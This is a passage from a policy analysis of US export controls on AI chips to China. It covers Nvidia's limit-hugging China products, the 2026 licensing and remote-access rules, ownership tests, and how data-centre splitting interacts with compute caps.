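### What the products suggest about the limit

The best public evidence for the 1,400 figure comes from Nvidia's later products. Its top gaming card, the RTX 5090, went on sale in January 2025 with a Chinese version called the RTX 5090D. To compare them with the export limits, one has to convert the "AI TOPS" rating that Nvidia advertises into TPP. A footnote in an Nvidia (2026) data sheet defines the rating as 4-bit operations with sparsity, the shortcut that TPP excludes. It doubles the figure, so

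TPP = (AI TOPS ÷ 2) × 4 = 2 × AI TOPS

and the TPP limit of 4,800 corresponds to a rating of 2,400.

Nvidia rated the RTX 5090 at 3,352 AI TOPS, a TPP of 6,704, and the RTX 5090D at 2,375, a TPP of 4,750, which is 1% below the limit. A year earlier, it had brought the RTX 4090D under the same limit by switching off cores. On the RTX 5090D, it left all 21,760 cores on and lowered only the speed of AI arithmetic, so games ran about as well as on the RTX 5090.

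The first RTX 5090D had the same memory as the RTX 5090, 32 gigabytes at 1,792 GB/s. In August 2025 Nvidia released a second version with the same AI rating but only 24 gigabytes, at 1,344 GB/s. No change in the published chip limits explains this reduction. The April letters are the most likely reason, and if so, their memory limit applied to gaming cards as well as data-centre chips.

Nvidia designed another new product, the RTX 6000D card, for running AI models in China. Reuters reported its bandwidth as 1,398 GB/s, which is 0.14% below 1,400 GB/s.

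The RTX 6000D sold badly. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Chinese firms showed little interest because they hoped Washington would soon allow more powerful chips. The Financial Times also reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the card.

Hoping for something better was reasonable at the time because the US government had reversed itself on the H20 in July 2025 and begun granting licences in August, with President Trump asking for 15% of the revenue. But Nvidia, which had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the letters arrived, sold only about $50 million in the quarter after the licences. AMD did somewhat better, reporting about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025.

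### The B30A

In August 2025 Reuters also reported that Nvidia was developing a much stronger chip for China, the B30A. Nvidia's flagship B300 has two dies and the B30A would have had one, giving it about half the computing power while keeping fast memory and fast links to other chips.

The B300 performs roughly 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second without the sparsity shortcut, for a TPP of about 60,000. The B30A would have half that, about 30,000, which is more than six times the upper limit, so Nvidia could not have sold it in China without a licence. Nvidia needed political permission, and the only figure it had was an informal one from Trump, who had said that month that he might allow a version of the Blackwell generation, to which the B300 belongs, with its performance cut by 30% to 50%.

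The White House said in November 2025 that it was not interested in selling Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips to China at that time. Nvidia could check its own designs against a published limit, but this statement didn't give one.

### The RTX PRO 5500

Nvidia quietly introduced its next card for this market, the RTX PRO 5500, which is made for workstations, or powerful professional computers. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, knew of a product page but no press release or formal announcement in September 2026.

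TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* reports that the RTX PRO 5500 and the RTX 5090 use the same die with 170 of its 192 blocks of processing cores switched on, which gives each card 21,760 cores. The RTX PRO 5500 has 84 gigabytes of memory, compared with 32 on the RTX 5090, but its bandwidth is 22% lower, at 1,398 GB/s rather than 1,792. Reuters had reported the same 1,398 GB/s for the RTX 6000D.

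The details of the memory make a coincidence hard to believe. According to TechRadar, the card carries 28 memory modules of 3 gigabytes each, on both sides of the board. If each module shares a 32-bit connection with the one on the opposite side, there are 14 connections, or 448 data lines. (Lilly notes that one of Nvidia's partners lists 416, and suspects a misprint. He is probably right, since 416 lines would serve 26 modules, or 78 gigabytes.) The RTX 5090 sends 28 gigabits a second down each line. At that speed the new card would reach

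448 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,568 GB/s

so narrowing the connection was not enough to bring it under 1,400. Nvidia also slowed the memory. At 25 gigabits a second the result would be exactly 1,400 GB/s, and the listed 1,398 implies a speed of about 24.96. It is difficult to think of an engineering reason for shaving off that last fraction, but a legal limit that applies at "1,400 or more" would explain it.

Whether the card's TPP is also under its limit is less clear. Nvidia's ratings for other cards built on the same die give a range for what the hardware could do:

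| Card | Active core blocks | AI TOPS | TPP | Memory, GB | Bandwidth, GB/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 188 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 96 | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090 | 170 | 3,352 | 6,704 | 32 | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090D, second version | 170 | 2,375 | 4,750 | 24 | 1,344 |
| RTX PRO 5000 | 110 | 2,064 | 4,128 | 48 or 72 | 1,344 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 170 | Not established | Not established | 84 | 1,398 |

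By comparison with three other Nvidia cards, the RTX PRO 5500 would have a TPP well over 4,800 if Nvidia let it run at full speed. Nvidia rates the RTX PRO 6000 at 4,000 AI TOPS, and scaling that down to the 5500's 170 blocks gives a TPP of about 7,230. Nvidia rates the smaller RTX PRO 5000 at 2,064 AI TOPS, and scaling that up gives about 6,380. The RTX 5090, which also has 170 blocks, has a TPP of 6,704.

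Two explanations could reconcile this with reports that the card complies with the export rules. Nvidia may have lowered the AI rate, as it did on the RTX 5090D, in which case the TPP is probably about 4,750. Or the card may be over the limit and go to China under a licence or the notification exception. The first explanation seems much more likely, because Nvidia had already made the same cut on the same die, and because a seller that expected to need approval for millions of cards would have little reason to reduce memory bandwidth to within 2 GB/s of an unpublished limit. The calculations below assume a TPP of 4,750.

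The RTX PRO 5500 is also exempt from the lower limits because it is a workstation card, and those limits apply only to products "designed or marketed" for data centres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,750 and the same die area of about 750 square millimetres would have a density of 6.3 and fall in the upper tier.

### Orders for six million cards

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s at about $11,400 each, according to unnamed sources cited in Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Total orders from China exceeded six million. Stan, citing the same reporting, adds that the three companies plan to use the cards mainly for inference, which means the cards would run in data centres rather than in desktop computers.

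Buyers will not get many of the cards soon. One source told Reuters that buyers might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for, and another said Nvidia could make at most three million of the cards for the whole world in 2027. Nvidia has promised samples in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. Two sources expect it to give much of its manufacturing capacity to Rubin, its next generation of data-centre chips.

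Two weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* reported a worse outlook, citing a Bloomberg report that Nvidia would deliver tens of thousands of cards over the next few months. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because one covers a few months and the other may cover the whole order.

Chinese companies have agreed to pay $11,400 for a die that launched in a $1,999 gaming card. TechRadar found a US reseller listing the RTX PRO 5500 at $17,999, so American customers, who face no export limit, would pay even more. Much of the markup must therefore come from the extra memory, the professional market and a worldwide shortage rather than from the controls.

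### January 2026: a limit drawn around two chips

Unlike the 2022 and 2023 rules, the rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January loosens export controls. It replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, if the applicant meets a list of conditions. Every chip that needed a licence before the rule still needs one.

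BIS named two examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The MI325X performs about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 20,920.

| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Eligible on these numbers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
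| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B30A, as reported | About 30,000 | About 4,000 | No |
| B300 | About 60,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is 0.4% below the TPP limit, closer than any of Nvidia's three China chips of 2023 came to theirs. AMD launched it in 2024, more than a year before the rule, so the small margin is not evidence that the chip was designed to fit the limit. BIS evidently set the limit by rounding up from the TPP of the fastest chip it was willing to consider.

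A company may have designed a product to fall just under a limit, or a regulator may have set the limit just above an existing product, so bunching alone doesn't show that companies engineered around the rule. The dates usually show which happened. The RTX 5090D came more than a year after its limit was published, while the MI325X came before its limit.

The B30A is also ineligible because of its TPP alone. Nvidia could presumably bring the chip's TPP below 21,000 by switching off about a third of its computing power, but the other conditions make this redesign nearly useless. BIS describes the eligible chips as those already commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. More importantly, the rule caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States.

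A company that has shipped 400,000 units of a chip to US customers may export up to half that number, 200,000, to China. If it designs a special version for China that has no US customers, it may export none. To raise the cap, a company would have to sell more of the same chip in the US, and faking those sales would be expensive.

The rule's introduction expresses the cap in units of "the product", but the binding text uses aggregate TPP "for the same advanced computing commodities". The two methods give the same limit for identical chips. They could give different limits if an exporter treated a slower Chinese version and a faster American version as one product, because a cap on aggregate TPP would then allow more of the slower chips. The text seems to prevent this by identifying the chips by their specifications, including TPP, both kinds of bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power.

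Applicants must meet several other conditions:

- Exports may not delay any US customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for US users.
- The chips may not go to military or weapons uses, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.
- The applicant must list intended remote users from eight places, among them China, Russia and Iran.
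- A cloud provider may not hand over the weights of models trained on the chips to users whom the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
- The buyer must have physical security, and a US laboratory must test samples from every shipment.

Case-by-case review also applies only to exports from the United States. Chips that go to China directly from other countries still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so sellers must first bring them to the United States, where the laboratory can test them and the government can collect money. Trump had said in December 2025 that the United States would take a 25% share of H200 sales.

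BIS expected about 100 additional applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That seems low for a form on which applicants must account for global foundry capacity.

Nvidia said in February 2026 that the US government had approved small amounts of the H200 for Chinese customers, but that it had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Reuters reported in October that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had described the company's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips as effectively nothing. This suggests that few H200s had arrived by then. The orders for the RTX PRO 5500 suggest the same, since a company that could buy H200s freely would probably not order a workstation card with less than a third of the bandwidth.

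### Counting transistors at the factory

TSMC's difficulty with Biren showed that a factory may have to rely on its customer's account of a chip's performance. In 2024 investigators found a TSMC-made die in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC could not legally supply. BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due-diligence rule, which uses quantities that a factory can measure itself.

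Under the rule, BIS presumes that a logic chip made with a process at about the 16-nanometre level or finer belongs in the upper tier and is for data centres, so the factory needs a licence to send it to China. The presumption does not apply in the same way if BIS has approved or temporarily authorised the chip's designer. In that case, the factory may accept the designer's own statements about the chip.

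Other designers could avoid the restrictions mainly by keeping the finished package below 30 billion transistors. Either the chip's factory, if it was outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, or an approved packaging company had to confirm the count. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in data-centre AI chips, the limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

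The factory estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimetre, then adding up the results for all the dies in the package. At 90 million per square millimetre, roughly the density of a 7-nanometre process, the limit of 30 billion corresponds to 333 square millimetres of silicon. Two dies of 170 square millimetres in one package come to 30.6 billion, which is over the limit. The packaging company matters under this aggregation rule because a factory that ships bare dies cannot know how many will end up together.

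The transistor limit also blocks the H20's approach of using a large, partly idle die. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more needs a die of at least 500 square millimetres to stay out of both tiers. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a die that size counts as having 45 billion transistors, even if some of its circuits are switched off. An unapproved designer's chip would therefore pass the density test but fail the transistor test. A chip made with an older process could pass both, but it would use more power for the same work.

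Transistor count is still a poor measure of AI performance. The H100 gets a TPP of about 15,800 from 80 billion transistors, so 30 billion used equally well would give about 5,900, which is over the upper limit. Such a chip would legally need a licence whatever the factory's estimate, because meeting the transistor limit only removes the presumption. Conversely, a large networking chip may have more than 30 billion transistors but do hardly any AI arithmetic.

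In November 2026 BIS restricted these options in the same rule that introduced the limit on data centres. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule narrows the ways that factories and packaging companies can overcome the presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorised. The remaining options depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. Two identical chips can therefore be treated differently because different companies designed them. A designer can shrink a die more easily than it can change its parent company, though companies also restructure.

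### Did the limits cost China anything useful?

One reading is that each limit only changed which feature chipmakers redesigned, from links in 2022 to arithmetic in 2023 and then to memory bandwidth. After the April letters, Nvidia produced a workstation card with probably twice the H20's TPP and 2.6 times the memory capacity of the gaming card it was based on. The January 2026 rule requires applicants to disclose the memory capacity inside a chip's package but does not limit it.

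The other reading is that the buyers lost something each time, and that the losses grew. The chips can be compared with the best that Nvidia sold elsewhere in the same period:

| Chip for China | Compared with | Share of TPP | Share of memory bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H800 | H100 | About 100% | About 100% |
| H20 | H100 | 15% | 119% |
| RTX PRO 5500 | B300 | About 8%, if its TPP is 4,750 | 17% |

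By this comparison, the second reading is closer to the truth. The H800 and the H20 each matched or beat the H100 on at least one of the two measures, but the RTX PRO 5500 is far behind it on both. The RTX PRO 5500 also lacks the H20's dedicated links, so it exchanges data through an ordinary host connection at about 128 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H20.

With the 70-gigabyte model used earlier, the RTX PRO 5500's bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s allows at most 20 tokens a second for a single user, against 57 on the H20. The newer card's faster arithmetic helps when it serves many users at once, and it would overtake the H20 at about 106 users. But the model leaves only 14 gigabytes of the card's memory free, or about 130 megabytes for each of those users' conversations, and a long conversation can need a gigabyte or more. The H20 would therefore usually be the better chip for a model of this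 size. The RTX PRO 5500 could be the better choice for a smaller model, which leaves more memory for conversations.

Buyers can make up part of the loss by using more cards. Three of them cost about $34,000 and together have more memory bandwidth than one H20, but splitting a model between them means passing data over those slow connections for every token. The connections hardly matter for models that fit on one card, and a company can serve more users by installing more cards. Three million cards with a TPP of 4,750 would have the same combined rated arithmetic as about 900,000 H100s, though they would be much less suitable for a large training run.

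The limits on memory and arithmetic together seem to have worked better than either did alone, because a chip maker could no longer comply by cutting one and keeping the other high. It is harder to say how much they held back Chinese AI, because China's own regulators turned away some of the chips that the United States was willing to sell, and a production shortage is limiting the supply of the rest. If the RTX PRO 5500 is indeed exempt from the licence requirement, it has no volume cap like the H200's, and the number that reaches China will depend on how many Nvidia decides to make.

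## Can ownership, location or splitting a data centre keep computing power under a limit?

The export limits described so far apply to a chip and the country it is going to. They left a Chinese company two ways to use restricted chips without anyone redesigning them. It could buy them through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore, or rent time on them in someone else's data centre in Malaysia. Lennart Heim described the second option in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. He said AI chips are unlike missiles because the user doesn't need to have them nearby and "can dial in remotely."

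The US government closed most of the first opening in 2023 and part of the second in November 2026.

### Headquarters and parent companies

In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a test based on who is buying the chips as well as where they are going. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in China. The test also covers Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries.

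Adding subsidiaries doesn't change the result. If a Chinese company owns a Singaporean company that owns a Malaysian one, the Chinese company is the ultimate parent of both. BIS also chose to use headquarters rather than place of incorporation, which matters because Alibaba and Tencent are both incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

A company can still change who controls the buyer. A joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a Singaporean company has no obvious ultimate parent, and a Chinese investor with 40% of a data-centre operator is probably not its parent. But an investor that gives up control no longer decides what the chips do. It could regain much of that control by signing a long lease for the computing power, which is the second opening again.

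The headquarters test for the most powerful chips became uncertain in 2025. In January, BIS's AI Diffusion Rule imposed a worldwide licence requirement on those chips and moved their headquarters test into the same section of the regulations. In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, so the test was now in a section that BIS had said it would only partly enforce. The test for less powerful chips had not moved, and for a while the law was clearer for them than for the most powerful ones.

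The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) settled the question a year later, on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Asked whether the requirement still applied to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, BIS wrote that "the answer is yes". It reasoned that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule did not cover it. Genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the regulations could keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice".

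### The 50% rule for listed companies

A separate ownership test applies to companies on BIS's Entity List, such as Huawei and Biren. BIS lists organisations by name, and until 2025 a subsidiary not on the list could usually buy what its parent could not. In September 2025 BIS issued what exporters call the affiliates rule, which automatically extends the restrictions to any company in which listed companies hold 50% or more.

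The affiliates rule adds up the shares of different listed owners. If one holds 30% and another 25%, the total is 55% and the restrictions apply. A single listed owner with 49% falls just short of the 50% threshold, although BIS told exporters to treat a significant minority stake as a warning sign. An owner can get under 50% by selling a small stake to a friendly buyer, which costs much less than designing around the limits on chips.

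For AI chips, most of the restriction comes from the headquarters test, because it applies to every Chinese company, not just those BIS has named. The affiliates rule adds most in cases like the half-owned joint venture. If a company BIS has named owns the Chinese half, the 50% rule clearly applies, whichever company counts as the ultimate parent.

The United States suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. Unless the government extended the suspension, the rule is in force again.

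### A yearly allowance for each buyer

The AI Diffusion Rule also had a quantity limit that shows how counting by company can go wrong. In most countries outside the arms-embargoed group, each final recipient could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. These chips did not count towards the national cap that most countries faced, which was 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) over three years.

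A cap for each recipient gives a group of companies a reason to buy through several of them. If one company can get 1,700 H100s a year, ten can get 17,000. Thirty could together receive 807 million TPP in a year, which is more than the country's three-year cap. Setting up a company costs very little compared with 1,700 H100s, so such a cap is weak unless the rule counts recipients under common control together and someone checks who controls them.

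According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, each recipient had to sign a certification and tell BIS when it reached its yearly maximum, and BIS had to receive advance notice of any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, which is about 200 H100s. Officials could have noticed ten related buyers in one city from these filings, but the filings would not have stopped the sales. Buyers could also easily avoid triggering the advance notice by splitting a full allowance into nine smaller shipments.

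Larger buyers could move between caps. In an example on its website, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that chips licensed to an ordinary company would count against the host country's allocation. If the company then gained approval as a National Validated End User, it would get its own allocation and stop using the country's. The same chips in the same building could therefore count against different caps, depending on their owner's status.

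BIS also acknowledged that one company may own a data centre, another guard it, a third own the chips and a fourth use them. It decided that the owner of the chips should apply for the status.

BIS shelved the rule two days before it was to take effect (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*), so nobody found out how companies would have used the allowance. BIS formally rescinded the allowance in November 2026.

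### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

The headquarters test did not cover rented computing, because a Chinese customer of a Malaysian data centre never receives a chip. The customer sends in data and programs and gets results back.

In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud services was not subject to its export regulations, and it repeated that view in 2014. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It concludes that, before November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves could not be sent. Other restrictions could still apply, for instance if the provider knew that a customer was working on weapons.

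So a company that rented H100s to a Chinese customer before November 2026 could cite two written opinions, which are a fairly strong answer to the government's suggestion that such arrangements circumvented existing rules.

### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS could have declared that renting out computing power is an export. Wiley notes that it did not fully overturn its earlier view, though it narrowed it considerably. It attached a condition to the chips instead. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if all of these are true:

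1. The chips, or the computers containing them, are in the controlled categories.
2. The data centre will give companies from China, Macau or the other D:5 countries direct or indirect access to computing power. Nationality again depends on headquarters or ultimate parent.
3. The access comes to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.
4. The supplier has "knowledge" of this.

The word "indirect" covers resellers. If a Malaysian operator rents chips to a Singaporean cloud company that rents them on to a Chinese developer, the developer's access still counts.

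Under US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided the facts. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes BIS's growing emphasis on this full definition as the most important trend in enforcement. A chip seller therefore can't protect itself by not asking who the customers are. BIS also expects data centres, foreign factories and exporters to investigate their customers' owners.

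A seller can investigate thoroughly and still be wrong a year later if the data centre has taken on new customers. The rule covers this because US export law has long defined an item's "transfer" within a country to include a change in its use, even if the item stays where it is. An operator that bought 1,000 H100s to serve Japanese banks must therefore get a licence before renting them to a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export.

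The usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply either, so a company can't use it by building the chips into a foreign-made server. Under that allowance, a foreign-made product with a low enough share of controlled US parts can fall outside US jurisdiction.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit on 19 November are harder to fit into this scheme, because they might not receive any new chips or change what they do. BIS gave them 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat seems to be mainly that they will not get more chips, which is still serious for an operator that expects to replace its hardware every few years.

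BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users, because it does not see the same security threat in them. This is the only part of the rule that depends entirely on what the customer runs. The same chips could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. Their TPP would stay the same, so someone has to look at the customer's work to detect the change of use.

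### How many chips make 12 million TPP?

The limit corresponds to fewer chips with every new generation.

| Hardware | TPP each | Most that fit within the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 60,000 | About 200 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips (GB200 NVL72) | About 2.9 million | 4 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips (GB300 NVL72) | About 4.3 million | 2 |

A single rack of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, may exceed the limit. Nvidia has announced a 72-chip rack with two ratings for 4-bit arithmetic: 3.6 quintillion operations a second for running models (a TPP of 14.4 million) and 2.5 quintillion for training them (a TPP of about 10 million). Whether a data centre could rent one rack to a Chinese customer without a licence would therefore depend on which rating BIS accepts as the theoretical peak.

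The limit is also slightly stricter for newer chips. A B300's high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which it does about three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic. A group of 200 B300s has the same TPP as 757 H100s but does about a third less 8-bit work.

A customer renting 757 H100s all year would pay about $13 million at the $2 an hour per chip that Clark assumed. That is a small budget for an AI developer, so start-ups and ordinary business users could stay under the limit, but a large laboratory that gets its computing from one place could not.

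The rule counts only chips in the categories covered by the limits on individual chips, so it does not count a card that Nvidia designed to stay outside those categories. If the RTX PRO 5500 has a TPP of 4,750, as seems likely, a Malaysian data centre could rent 10,000 of them to a Chinese company. Their combined TPP would be 47.5 million, about four times the limit, but this rule would not require a licence. The customer would use them mainly to run smaller models.

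### One operator with two sites

Building two data centres instead of one does not get around the limit if they are linked, and a digital link is enough. The rule adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities on a common network that pool their resources, share work and copy each other's data, so that they run as "a unified whole".

For example, an operator might rent 500 H100s to Chinese companies at a site in Johor and another 500 at a site in Bangkok. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit, but together they provide 15.8 million, which is over it. If one piece of software assigns customers' jobs to whichever site has free chips, and both sites hold copies of the customers' data, the sites are linked and the operator's suppliers need a licence. If the sites share only a brand and a billing department, they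 are probably not linked.

The result is much less clear for cases in between. The operator might replicate data from Johor to Bangkok every night as a backup but never balance workloads between the two sites. The sites are separate if the definition requires linked sites to do everything it lists. But if the list only gives examples of acting as a unified whole, BIS could treat them as one.

An operator that separates its sites can't fill idle chips at one site with work from the other, and no customer can use all 1,000 chips for one job. On the assumptions used earlier, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 146 days on 1,000 H100s and 292 days on 500. This aggregation rule is therefore reasonably well designed for training, because the operator escapes it by giving up the combined computing power that BIS is worried about. The rule works less well for running finished models, since each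 site can run its own copies and hardly needs the other.

It is also unclear whether the limit applies to all customers at a site combined or to each one separately. BIS refers in one place to access for "an entity" from the listed countries and in another to access for "companies". If five unrelated Chinese customers rent 200 H100s each, the total is 15.8 million TPP, but each customer has only about 3.2 million. The limit probably applies to the total, since the word "aggregate" would otherwise add little, but an operator might want written confirmation.

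Shared clusters raise a similar question about which chips to count. A Chinese customer might use at most 500 H100s at any moment in a pool of 5,000, with the software choosing a different 500 each time. Any 500 of the chips total 7.9 million TPP, and the whole pool totals 79 million. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest, which would at least make the smaller number easier to defend.

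### One customer with several operators

The rule is much weaker when the customer splits its computing power between operators. In a second hypothetical case, a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of four unrelated companies in four countries. Each operator provides 11.1 million TPP, which is under the limit, but the developer has 2,800 H100s in total, or 44.3 million TPP, which is 3.7 times the limit.

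The rule counts the computing power each data centre provides, not the total a customer rents from several. Unrelated data centres are not obviously linked, and their operators would not normally know what the others are renting out. The customer knows the total, but it is not exporting or transferring any chips.

The customer would gain little from the split if the four groups had to exchange corrections after every batch. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one full set of corrections in 16-bit numbers takes up 140 gigabytes, which takes about 11 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. A group of 700 H100s can process a batch of 4 million tokens in about 3 seconds, so the groups would be idle nearly 80% of the time.

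However, researchers have developed training methods in which separate groups of chips exchange corrections only once every few hundred batches. With an exchange every 500 batches, each group would work for about 25 minutes and then wait 11 seconds. These methods can make training less efficient, but the connection would no longer be the main obstacle. To run models or many small experiments, the customer doesn't need the four groups to communicate at all.

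The customer could also create the link. If the developer's own software moves work among the four data centres and keeps their data synchronised, the facilities arguably operate as a unified whole "through digital links". Each operator would then need a licence because of something its customer did, possibly without the operator's knowledge. The knowledge test would protect an operator that could not have found out. BIS would have to decide whether operators should ask customers what else they rent. It has some reason to say yes, because it says the rule is meant to limit access to computing power on a scale suitable for advanced models.

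### Five more countries

The same rule also makes location more important. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are, because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. The government can add other countries. Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt, as long as the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

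The table applies the three tests, for headquarters, location and remote access, to some invented buyers of H100s.

| Buyer | Licence needed before 19 November 2026? | Licence needed now? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes, because of its parent | Yes |
| Malaysian operator in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No | Yes, because of its location |
| Japanese operator in Japan renting 1,000 H100s to Chinese companies | No | Yes, because of remote access |
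| US operator in Malaysia renting 500 H100s to Chinese companies | No | No, with monthly reports |
| US operator in Malaysia renting 1,000 H100s to Chinese companies | No | Yes, because of remote access |

A Malaysian operator could avoid the location test by building in a country that is not on the list. That would not help it serve Chinese companies above 12 million TPP, because the remote-access limit applies everywhere. The host country might also not welcome the business, because attracting it could put the country's other access to US chips at risk. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

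### Nvidia's 51% requirement

Nvidia had already set its own limit. On 7 November 2026, nine days before BIS released the rule, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* that the company was requiring foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China.

This test is based on a proportion, so it gives companies different incentives from the limit in the BIS rule. Renting out an H100 at $2 an hour brings in about $17,500 a year if it is always in use. The three invented operators below rent out only H100s.

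| Operator's yearly revenue | Revenue from China | H100s rented to Chinese customers | Meets Nvidia's 51%? | Within BIS's 12 million TPP? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million | $5 million | About 285 | No | Yes |
| $50 million | $30 million | About 1,700 | No | No |
| $1 billion | $400 million | About 22,800 | Yes | No, if at one site or linked sites |

The largest operator rents 80 times as many chips to Chinese customers as the smallest, yet the largest passes Nvidia's test and the smallest fails. An operator can also keep all its Chinese customers and pass by merging with a company that has none. Because the test uses a percentage, it encourages operators to combine, unlike a fixed cap on each data centre, which encourages splitting. Whether an operator passes would also depend on whether payments from a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary count as Chinese revenue.

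The 51% threshold makes more sense as a way for Nvidia to manage its legal risk than as a limit on China's computing power, which it does little to restrict. A supplier that knows a customer earns most of its money from China would find it hard to deny knowing where the computing power goes. After BIS released the rule, Nvidia also warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to legal action (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

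Cloud providers were unhappy with the 51% requirement. Udinmwen quoted one reaction: "It will definitely hurt business." On the BIS rule, Morrison Foerster singled out the 12 million limit and the method of adding up sites as points companies should consider commenting on before the 19 January 2027 deadline.

The way the government made the rule also drew criticism. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS is the agency with the engineers and the licensing records, so having others write the rule may help explain why it sets a precise number but is much less clear about what to count towards it.

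China objected to the rule as a whole. On 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally on remote access, as reported in EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

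## Can a model stay under a training-compute limit without losing capability?

A rule on training compute, such as the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, is based on the number of operations used to train a model. Renting computing power from several operators can keep each of them under a limit, but it doesn't reduce that number. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that developers would find such a rule hard to escape, because cutting compute to get under the limit produces a less capable and therefore less risky model. If they are right, the only models that escape the rule are ones it no longer needs to cover.

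The argument rests on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. In the best-known one, from a 2022 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, a model's prediction error L falls roughly as

L − L₀ ∝ C^(−0.15)

where C is training compute and L₀ is a floor that no amount of training removes. Halving the compute leaves the removable part of the error 11% larger, and cutting it to a tenth leaves it 41% larger. Trimming a run from 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to 10^25 adds only 1.4%.

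The formula holds for one architecture, one training method and one level of data quality. Developers change all three, and they also improve models after the main training run and while customers are using them.

### Hooker's objection

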